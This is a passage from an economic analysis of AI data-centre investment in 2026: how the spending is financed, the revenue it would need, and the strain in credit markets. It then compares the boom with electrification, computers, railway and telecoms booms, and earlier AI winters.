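| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

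The percentages are rough because they divide the companies' worldwide spending by US output alone. The totals also include things like Amazon's warehouses. But spending was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, so most of the increase since then is probably for AI.

Wachter and Wachter's 2026 forecast already looks low. They expected the four companies other than Oracle to spend $690 billion over the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' third-quarter reports and finds that they now plan to spend $720–740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft recently lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

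S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts more than $1.3 trillion of investment in 2027 from six companies, the five above and SpaceX. Growth may stop after that. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

### Where the money comes from

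Free cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in, minus its capex. For Fitzgerald's four companies, it fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. They still report large profits because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Alphabet generally assumes that a server lasts six years, so buying $60 billion of servers reduces its cash by $60 billion at once but its profit by only $10 billion a year. When a company pays for a data centre from its own cash, its shareholders carry the risk. If the data centre earns nothing, the shares lose value, but the company doesn't miss a debt payment.

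Companies with good credit can also sell bonds. The bond manager Bryan Whalen expects net sales of investment-grade corporate bonds to double in 2026, from about half a trillion dollars, with almost all of the increase going to AI data centres (Thoelcke, 2026, *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?*). Amazon's ordinary bonds are backed by the whole company, so one unprofitable data centre doesn't harm bondholders as long as the retail and cloud businesses make money. Amazon has also announced up to $80 billion of financing secured on the hardware it buys (徐, 2026, *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”*). Chips are poor security for a long loan because they lose value quickly.

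Weaker companies often turn to private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, borrowed $7.5 billion from a group that included funds run by Blackstone and Carlyle and a manager of Canadian pension money. The funds' investors bear the loss if CoreWeave can't pay. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the lenders are counting on customers to renew or on somebody else wanting the same computers when the contracts end. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, describes these and similar arrangements.

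A company can also rent a data centre that somebody else owns. Meta owns 20% of the venture behind Hyperion, its site in Louisiana, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. A special-purpose company, Beignet, raised roughly $27 billion of debt for the project, about 90% of the project's value. Beignet has $1.12 of cash available for every $1 of debt payments due, so an 11% fall in that cash would leave it short. Meta's leases can run until 2049, but it has the option to leave every four years. If it leaves, the site goes up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall between the sale price and an agreed minimum.

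This arrangement moves some of the risk to Beignet's lenders, but Meta keeps much of it. Ordinary leases also leave a company with risk, because it must keep paying for years even if it stops needing the space. Meta's future lease obligations have reached $355.7 billion, according to 金融界's *标普将Meta评级展望调至负面，维持AA-评级并称其AI创收能力弱于同行* (2026). Alphabet has $152 billion of leases that haven't started and similar obligations, plus $924 billion of purchase commitments. Capex figures leave out most of these commitments until the company takes delivery, so they understate how much the companies have already agreed to spend.

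Suppliers sometimes give guarantees to help their customers borrow. Nvidia, the biggest maker of AI chips, has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. Alphabet backs part of the rent that a start-up, Fluidstack, owes to the data-centre company TeraWulf, and received a stake in TeraWulf. Lenders who wouldn't trust Fluidstack to pay the rent may well trust Alphabet. But such guarantees tend to fall due at the same time. In a slump, Nvidia would have to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity just when its own chip sales were falling.

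In the most controversial deals, a supplier funds its customer. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a start-up that then buys $10 billion of its chips, the chipmaker records $10 billion of sales although no money has come in from outside. In effect it has swapped chips for shares, and its shareholders now depend on the start-up's success. Whalen says Nvidia is financing more than 200 companies that buy its products. Nvidia told investors in August that some people would call this circular financing, but that it disagreed.

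How circular a deal is depends on who pays in the end. Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Amazon's money could therefore cover at most 30% of that spending. The rest must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

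Selling new shares is the safest way for a company to raise money, because it never has to repay the buyers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out its plan to go public by selling about 801 million new shares at $70–78 each. That would raise $56–63 billion before fees, only about 7% of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing.

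All these methods spread the risk among more people but don't diversify it much. When S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative in October, it did the same for Beignet and for the company that finances another Meta site, in Texas. A fund that had bought the debt of both sites to diversify was still relying on Meta's credit for both.

### What the data centres would have to earn

Suppose that investors want a 10% return on the $755 billion of assets bought in 2026. The owners must recover the purchase price before the assets wear out or become obsolete, plus 10% a year on whatever they haven't yet recovered. As with a mortgage, the equal yearly payment is

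annual earnings needed = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

where r is the return and n is the number of years the assets last. Over five years this comes to about $199 billion a year, and over three years to $304 billion. These are earnings after running costs such as electricity and staff. If running costs take 40 cents of each dollar of sales, leaving a margin of 60%, the revenue needed is $332 billion or $506 billion.

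This treats all the assets alike, although buildings outlast chips. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres, which it expects to last seven to forty years. The last two rows of the table use this split and an assumed building life of twenty years.

| How long the assets last | Earnings needed per year | Revenue needed per year |
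|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5 years | $199 billion | $332 billion |
| Everything lasts 3 years | $304 billion | $506 billion |
| Equipment 5 years, buildings 20 | $160 billion | $267 billion |
| Equipment 3 years, buildings 20 | $228 billion | $381 billion |

Actual AI revenue is well below all of these. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Their combined revenue was $27 billion, or $108 billion at an annual rate. That is about a third of the revenue needed in the simple five-year case and a fifth of that needed in the three-year case.

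The comparison leaves out AI sales by Microsoft, Alphabet and many smaller companies, as well as the benefit from new computers that improve advertising or search instead of earning money separately. But it also counts all of the two laboratories' revenue, when they pay only part of it to the owners of data centres. Adding the cloud companies' sales would not fix this. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had sales of $46 billion in the quarter, but much of that has nothing to do with AI, and some of it comes from Anthropic, whose revenue is already counted.

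Growth could close the gap quickly. Both laboratories' revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters. At that rate, their combined revenue would reach $332 billion a year in about three quarters and $506 billion in about a year. But Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were no higher at the end of November than two months earlier. Competition is also pushing prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

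The revenue needed will also grow, because $755 billion is only one year's spending. S&P Global Ratings expects spending of $1.3 trillion in 2027, which would require about another $570 billion of revenue a year on the five-year assumptions. Even if the companies held spending at $755 billion a year, they would eventually have five years' purchases in use at once and need about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year. The consulting firm Bain estimates that about $2 trillion a year of new AI revenue will be needed by 2030, according to a commentary on interest.co.nz. That is more than eighteen times what the two laboratories earn now.

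### The debt market in the autumn of 2026

Some lenders began to doubt that the revenue would come in time. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, Axios and the *New York Times*. A few large deals can dominate a month's total, so the 80% fall probably overstates lenders' loss of confidence.

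CoreWeave had the most visible trouble. Its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week of October. It owed $640 million of interest in its latest quarter, more than its operating income. Investors were selling its bonds due in 2032 at about 80 cents on the dollar, which gives a buyer a yield of roughly 15%. SB Energy, which the Japanese investment company SoftBank controls, has put its stock-market listing on hold. It has yet to complete a data centre and needs $174 billion to build what it has promised, mostly to OpenAI.

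The strain also reached much stronger companies. Amazon reported on 29 October that its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was −$42.4 billion, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its shares initially fell 5%. The next day S&P changed its outlook for Meta from stable to negative, which means it may lower Meta's rating within about two years. S&P expects Meta's capex to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027. Meta's debt was about 0.1 times its annual earnings in 2025, and S&P warns that the ratio could exceed 1.0 in 2027 if AI brings in less money than expected. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) quotes S&P's view that Meta's ability to make money from AI is "more limited than that of its peers".

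None of this means that Meta is close to defaulting. Its rating is still AA−, the fourth-highest grade, and a one-step cut would leave it well within investment grade. Amazon made a profit of $20.7 billion in the quarter, and customers have been buying what it builds. Sales at AWS grew 39.3% in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes they can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, though he has an obvious reason to sound confident.

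Anthropic's accounts contain better evidence that computing power is still scarce. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blames computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. If there were too many data centres, owners would probably rent out their idle computers cheaply. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%. OpenAI is in a weaker position, and its adjusted losses grew in the same quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

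The biggest companies could also still borrow. Schmedders reports that so much new AI debt came to market after late October that bond prices fell. S&P analysts told 徐 that credit spreads, the extra interest borrowers pay compared with a government, had widened for the largest cloud companies between September 2025 and July 2026 but were still low for the technology sector as a whole. Lenders seem to have been distinguishing between borrowers rather than withdrawing from AI.

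The price of credit affects the revenue needed less than the life of the assets does. In the simple five-year case, raising the required return from 10% to 15% increases the revenue needed by 13%, from $332 billion to $375 billion, while cutting the life of the assets from five years to three increases it by 52%. Access to credit also matters more than its price, because a data-centre company that can't find a lender has to stop building. Whalen thinks Mark Zuckerberg cares little whether Meta borrows at 6% or 8% as long as it gets the money.

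Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used the case of Anthropic to argue that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing at the leading laboratories. Events in the autumn haven't overturned this conclusion, but the laboratories depend partly on builders with much weaker credit. Anthropic has a $45 billion deal with Nscale, a data-centre company that had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans nearly 500,000. Anthropic can withdraw if a large site in West Virginia is late, but it would then have to find the capacity elsewhere.

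### Is it a bubble?

People often call any fast rise in prices a bubble. Economists use the word more narrowly, and Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give the usual definition:

price = fundamental value + bubble.

An asset's fundamental value is what its future earnings are worth today. The bubble is whatever buyers pay on top because they expect to sell to somebody else for more. If they want a return of 10% a year, the bubble must grow at that rate too, so an excess of $100 has to become $161 after five years. When buyers stop expecting this growth, the excess disappears. Nobody can observe the fundamental value directly. An investor who expects AGI by 2030 and one who expects better office software will calculate very different values for the same data centre, and both may be rational.

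The argument that AI is a bubble starts from the gap between spending and revenue. The research firm Gartner projects that data-centre owners' AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what they need to cover costs and earn a decent return. Circular deals may also make demand look larger than it is. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), the investor Cahn argued that only AGI could justify the spending then proposed for the coming decade. Since then, OpenAI's annualised revenue has grown about fourfold from about $12 billion, and Anthropic's more than thirteenfold from about $5 billion, so he was too pessimistic about what models short of AGI could earn. But spending has also grown enormously, and current revenue still doesn't justify it.

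S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) makes a good case for the other side. Investment is higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but the financing is not as fragile as it was then. In 2021, S&P 500 companies held cash worth 3.3 times their annual capital spending, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. Compared with their own history, the big AI spenders' shares also look less expensive relative to earnings than the rest of the index, whereas a bubble in those shares should have made them look more expensive.

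But companies have been running down that cash since 2021, partly to pay for data centres. S&P Global names the move from cash to debt as the main risk, and its ratings division expects all six big spenders to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027.

In May 2026 Wang and Chen found solid earnings behind the largest chip and cloud companies, but signs of a bubble in privately held AI laboratories, low-profit application companies and speculative data-centre projects. Events in the autumn fit this fairly well, since CoreWeave and SB Energy suffered far more than Amazon. Anthropic fits it less well, because its revenue has grown much faster than most companies' revenue ever does. These parts of the industry also depend on one another, so a bubble in one may not stay localised. Schmedders points out that trouble could spread without a large customer defaulting. If Meta or Microsoft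 merely cut their plans, investors might mark down several projects at once, and lenders might then refuse to refinance the others.

Several measurements would help to settle the question. The rental price of computing power is perhaps the most useful, because it responds quickly and is hard to disguise. If short-term capacity becomes cheaper than capacity under long contracts, the industry has probably built too much. The rent that four-year-old chips still earn would show whether the three-year or the five-year calculation is more accurate. *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) also suggests tracking how fully companies use their data centres, how much cash these generate, whether the market can absorb the debt, and how many sites actually get power.

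Revenue is a good test only if it comes from customers who can afford to keep paying. Sales to a start-up that depends on its supplier's investment are weak evidence, as are trial projects that a business will cancel at its next budget review. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents reported a meaningful effect of AI on operating profit. If that share stays flat while AI bills rise, many customers will eventually look for savings.

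S&P Global divides investment booms into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. A boom turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that revenue will accelerate and capex growth will ease in 2028, and that free cash flow will recover in 2029. It has also said that debt staying above 1.0 times earnings and free cash flow remaining negative after 2028 would count against Meta.

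## Why did earlier technologies take decades to pay off, and will AI?

S&P Global Ratings assumes that AI revenue will accelerate in 2028. For that to happen, businesses would have to find uses worth paying for within about two years. Earlier general-purpose technologies took much longer to pay off. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but electricity did little to raise measured productivity in American factories until the 1920s. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and many people now apply the same argument to AI.

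### How factories switched to electricity

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work required a different order.

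At first, factory owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In the 1890s, a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Engineers then began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors arranged this way, so one department could stop its machines without affecting the others. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving lowered those costs by less than 1%.

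The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and use cranes to move materials anywhere in the building. New factories could have one storey and lighter roofs. Manufacturers who had switched to electric driving often reported that output rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers, according to a 1901 summary by the engineer F. B. Crocker. These were early enthusiasts describing their own factories, but the national figures eventually rose too. The table combines Devine's data with shares from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, and David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

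| Year | Electric motors' share of US factory power | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 87 | 111 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because many factories bought motors while keeping their old engines and shafts. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

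By 1904 most observers already expected unit drive to eventually replace group drive for nearly all large tools, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. But unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Owners would also have lost money by scrapping steam-powered factories that still worked. Grid power became cheap only after about 1914–17. In the 1920s companies built many new factories, which they could design around electricity from the start.

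Electricity was one of several causes of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's 1990 paper, reports that electric motors statistically account for about half of the acceleration in productivity.

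Britain shows that fast adoption doesn't guarantee a large payoff. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright think schooling was one reason Britain gained less than America. American high schools were producing workers who could easily learn new routines, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining without an adequate replacement.

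### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer to pay off. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that it added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its effect peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, eighty to a hundred years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

Computers paid off faster, at least counting from the first microprocessors in the early 1970s. According to the official figures that David cites, US output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Companies were installing personal computers during much of this slowdown. Growth then recovered to about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 before slowing again.

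David describes mistakes like the motor in the basement. Many companies used personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes, which used only a fraction of what the new machines could do. Employees who could now produce a letter faster spent some of the time they saved on its layout, or on getting the software to work. The better-looking letters did not necessarily increase the company's sales.

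By these dates, the wait was eighty to a hundred years for steam, about forty for electricity and about twenty-five for computers. Shorter waits would be encouraging for AI, but three cases don't establish a trend, and the pattern depends on when one starts counting. If the computer age began with the first commercial machines of the early 1950s, the wait was about 45 years, no shorter than for electricity. The comparison also includes only technologies that succeeded, and leaves out inventions that people expected to transform the economy but that never did.

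Part of the delay is arithmetic. Suppose a new method halves the cost of production and a share *s* of production has switched to it. The average cost is then 1 − 0.5*s*. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, *s* rises at a speed proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), so

productivity growth is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.5*s*).

This peaks when *s* is about 59%. David argues more generally that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after more than half of production has switched to it. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, mostly for a few functions, so by this reasoning its effect on national productivity figures should still be small. However, the formula assumes that the new method's advantage stays the same as it spreads, and AI's advantage is growing.

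### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve arises because accounts leave out most of what a company spends on reorganising. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson formalised the idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021).

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the company's work around AI instead of making anything to sell.

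| Year | Employees making products | Employees reorganising | Measured output | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 |

A company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. If it moves ten of them from production to developing a new way of working, measured productivity falls by 10%, even though everyone is working as hard as before. By the end of the second year, the company has given up 20 units of output to build this asset. From the third year, the new way of working adds 5 units a year. Statisticians see 100 employees producing 105 units and record a 5% rise in productivity, but the extra 5 units are a 25% annual return on an unrecorded investment of 20. The statistics therefore understate productivity while the company is investing and overstate it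 afterwards, so a graph of measured productivity dips and then rises like a J.

If the redesign had failed, productivity would have fallen in the same way for the first two years, so a fall is not evidence of a J-curve until a rise follows it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their model to computer hardware and software, using companies' stock-market values to estimate how much unrecorded investment accompanied each dollar of recorded investment. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, cites their main result, that US total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Most of the gap came from software. The gap had built up over decades, so the error in any one year's growth was much smaller. If investors overvalue technology companies, the method will also count some of the excess as useful investment.

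There is some direct evidence from AI in American manufacturing. Kristina McElheran and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 to compare factories that adopted industrial AI with those that didn't. Adoption reduced productivity and profits in the short run, mostly at older businesses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Companies that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, as the J-curve predicts, but this comparison covers only surviving businesses. The study also mostly concerns systems for running production lines, which are very different from today's language-model agents.

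There is less evidence on generative AI. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) estimates that adopting it cut US banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, and interprets the fall as the start of a J-curve. But the study has not found the later rise that would complete the curve, and it counts a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mention generative AI. Return on equity also measures profit rather than productivity.

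Software teams are a more convincing modern example of the motor on the old shaft. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews 67 sources and cites data on more than 10,000 developers using AI coding tools. They completed 98% more code changes, but people spent 91% more time reviewing code, and their organisations delivered software no faster. Writing code had sped up while the process around it stayed the same. Much of this evidence predates current agents, which can test and correct more of their own work.

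### Faster first use, slower deep use

New technologies now reach countries much sooner than they used to. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimates when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries began using a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was over a century for steamships, but about 15 years for personal computers and less than 10 for the internet.

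This measures when a country first uses a technology, not how much it uses it. A single computer in a government ministry counts as first use, but it makes little difference to national income. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap between when rich and poor countries first used new technologies had been shrinking, while the gap in how much they used them had been growing.

Generative AI has repeated this pattern in the United States. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of working-age Americans used it within two years of ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it became a mass-market product, and personal computers had reached about 20% after three. The comparison somewhat favours AI, because a family in 1981 had to buy an expensive machine, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT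 for free. At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

Heavy use of generative AI lagged far behind adoption. In 2024, only about 9% of workers used it every working day, and the first version of the paper estimated that it assisted with 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown considerably since then. Similarly, many factories had electric motors long before most of those factories changed how they worked.

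### AI as a "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy is the best-known modern use of this history. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute says people should think of AI as a "normal" technology, a tool that society adopts and controls, rather than as something like a separate, superintelligent species. This doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

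Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AGI is the wrong thing to wait for. In their list of essays, they summarise one from May 2025 as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. A June 2026 essay applies this to jobs, with the claim that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea of mass layoffs once AI becomes capable enough (quoted in Willison 2026, a programmer's blog). Software engineering has few regulatory barriers and AI is unusually good at it, so if engineers still have jobs, most other professions should be safer.

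The comparison between professions is reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong. Engineers kept their jobs when AI could do part of their work, which doesn't show what would happen if it could do all of it. In an August 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. They acknowledge that two cases are early evidence, and developers have since released stronger models.

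Carl-Benedikt Frey also thinks institutions will limit what AI achieves. Universities reward academics for publishing often, he told the World Economic Forum, so researchers with a powerful new tool tend to start more projects instead of going deeper into one. This spreads their attention more thinly and makes breakthroughs less likely. A better model wouldn't fix this, because the incentive to publish often would remain.

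Frey's historical examples cover who benefits from a technology as well as how much it produces. The gains from the first factories took decades to reach most people in Britain, which was not then a democracy. In the late nineteenth-century United States, public anger at monopolies and corruption led to a professional civil service and later to the regulation of monopolies, but these reforms also took several decades. Frey hopes that democracies will adapt to AI much faster.

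### What is different about AI

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it can, theahura argues, no jobs will be left for people, and developers can build such AI by paying people to record their work and training models on the recordings. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI will always need human colleagues. But most of the historical argument is about how long the change will take, and a technology that eventually replaces all human labour could still take thirty years to do so.

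Factories had to wait for power stations and cables before they could electrify, but AI reaches customers through computers and networks they already have. This existing infrastructure removes one of the main causes of the forty-year delay, although data centres may still run short of chips or power. It doesn't remove the other main cause, which was that owners already had working factories built around the old technology.

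AI also improves quickly while it spreads, as electricity did after a slower start. According to David, the real price of electricity fell 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Rapid improvement makes a technology worth adopting for more purposes, but it can encourage companies to wait. A manager who expects a much better model next year may reasonably postpone an expensive redesign built around this year's.

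The most important difference may be that AI can help with the reorganisation. Electric motors couldn't help design new factories, so companies had to wait while architects and engineers learned how to do it. AI agents can already rewrite old software or connect scattered records, and might eventually plan a whole department's work. If agents could do most of this, reorganisation, which was the slowest and most expensive part of earlier transitions, would be much quicker. Managers would still have to approve the changes, and staff and customers would have to accept them.

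AI could take longer to pay off than electricity did. Old factories wore out, so their owners eventually had to replace them and could choose a better design. David's 1990 paper points out that a company's information and procedures don't wear out in the same way. An insurer can keep using its old claims process indefinitely, and may change it only when a competitor threatens its business. New companies built around AI could pose that threat, since they have no old process to protect.

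### What history can say about the wait for AGI

David himself warned against using the electric motor to predict the pace of later technologies. In 1990 he thought it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but he stressed that a productivity surge need not follow and that computers need not spread along the same curve as motors. The motor's history also doesn't show whether AI will bring a surge or how quickly it will spread.

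The history of earlier technologies gives good reason to expect that the largest gains from today's AI will come in companies that redesign their work, and that countries with similar technology will get different results. It also makes an economy-wide payoff within two or three years look unlikely unless AI does much of the reorganising itself. It doesn't justify a specific forecast, such as twenty or forty years.

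We can learn much less from this history about when developers will build AGI. The delays came after the invention, while businesses learned to use it. Frank Sprague introduced reliable, efficient motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, more than thirty years before electricity supplied half of American factory power. Anyone who dated the invention of a good motor from factory statistics would have been wrong by decades, and the same could happen with AGI.

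## Do several investment cycles remain before general AI?

Electricity took decades to pay off after engineers had built good motors. Nobody has built AGI yet, and doing so may cost more than investors will pay before they lose patience. In that case the present boom might be only one of several, with slumps between them. The argument runs as follows:

1. AGI needs far more investment than a single boom can fund.
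2. Booms end when revenue falls too far behind spending.
3. Each slump holds up progress for years.
4. So AGI is several cycles, and probably decades, away.

No single published work seems to make the whole argument, but several people have argued for parts of it, and the economist Robin Hanson comes closest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that the boom then under way looks much like earlier ones and that human-level AI is probably at least a century away. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that AI booms have come roughly every thirty years. He estimates the wait by comparing how far AI has come in twenty years with how far it still has to go. If the remaining distance is five times as long, it will take a century at the same pace, and his own calculations gave several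 centuries.

Hanson's estimate depends on slow progress rather than on the price of AGI, and progress has since been fast. He also bet a colleague that products like GPT-3, an early language model, would earn less than $1 billion over about ten years. OpenAI alone took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that rising training costs could slow AI progress. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes him as saying that the largest training run of 2020 cost $3–5 million and that the cost then grew about 300-fold in five years. Another rise of that size would bring the cost of one training run to $500 billion in 2030, which he thinks technology companies couldn't afford. Unless AI has transformed the economy by then, he expects "a bit of an AI winter", after which AGI could take quite a long time. But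 he describes only one slowdown, and thinks AGI may well arrive before it.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how a new technology spreads through a network of buyers. When the potential market keeps growing, demand recovers soon after a bust and investors rush back in, creating repeated cycles in which each boom and bust tends to be larger than the last. This supports the expectation of more cycles, but a model of this kind can't be used to estimate what AGI would cost.

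### Railways, telecoms and the earlier AI booms

In the mid-1840s the British public rushed to buy shares in new railway companies. Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of line in 1846 alone, though companies never built about a third of the railways it approved. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by roughly two-thirds by 1850. Construction kept growing until 1847 because companies had already committed to the work. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the capital invested in railways as similar to AI's relative to the size of the economy, but the railway boom was probably larger at its peak. Building railways took about 7% of British national income in 1847, while capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders is about 2.4% of US output this year.

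American railways went through the cycle more than once. According to EconoFact, companies borrowed heavily to build new lines until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt, one of New York's biggest banks failed too, and the panic of 1873 followed. Building then resumed, and the network more than doubled before the next panic in 1893.

The railway booms are the best historical support for expecting several cycles, but trains already worked before the first boom, and each boom added more track. The argument about AGI is that several cycles will pass before the technology exists at all.

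Investors most often compare AI investment to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. American companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre-optic cable, much of it with borrowed money, because they believed internet traffic would soon fill it. Goswami reports that 85–95% of the fibre was still unused at the peak. The Nasdaq share index rose 572% between January 1995 and March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt, and demand took about a decade to absorb the spare capacity.

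AI spending is already a much larger share of US output than telecoms investment was at its peak, which Wachter and Wachter put at about 1.5%. Vanguard compares AI with four earlier investment cycles and finds that AI's share of the economy has generally risen faster.

AI has had two funding slumps, which researchers call AI winters. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, traces the first to programs that used formal logic and couldn't handle messy real-world problems. A 1966 American report judged machine translation a failure, and the 1973 Lighthill report criticised the field more broadly. The first winter lasted from the mid-1970s until about 1980.

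Expert systems ended the first AI winter. These programs applied hundreds of rules that engineers had collected by interviewing specialists. One of the best known, R1, worked out which parts a customer's minicomputer needed. By 1985 companies were investing around $1 billion a year. But the rules were expensive to write and maintain, the programs couldn't learn, and they gave unreliable answers to anything slightly outside their subject. Some also automated too little of the job. A program that diagnosed illnesses didn't help doctors much, because diagnosis takes up only a small part of their day. Firms had bought special computers to run expert systems, but ordinary workstations could soon do the same work for far less money. The second winter lasted from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

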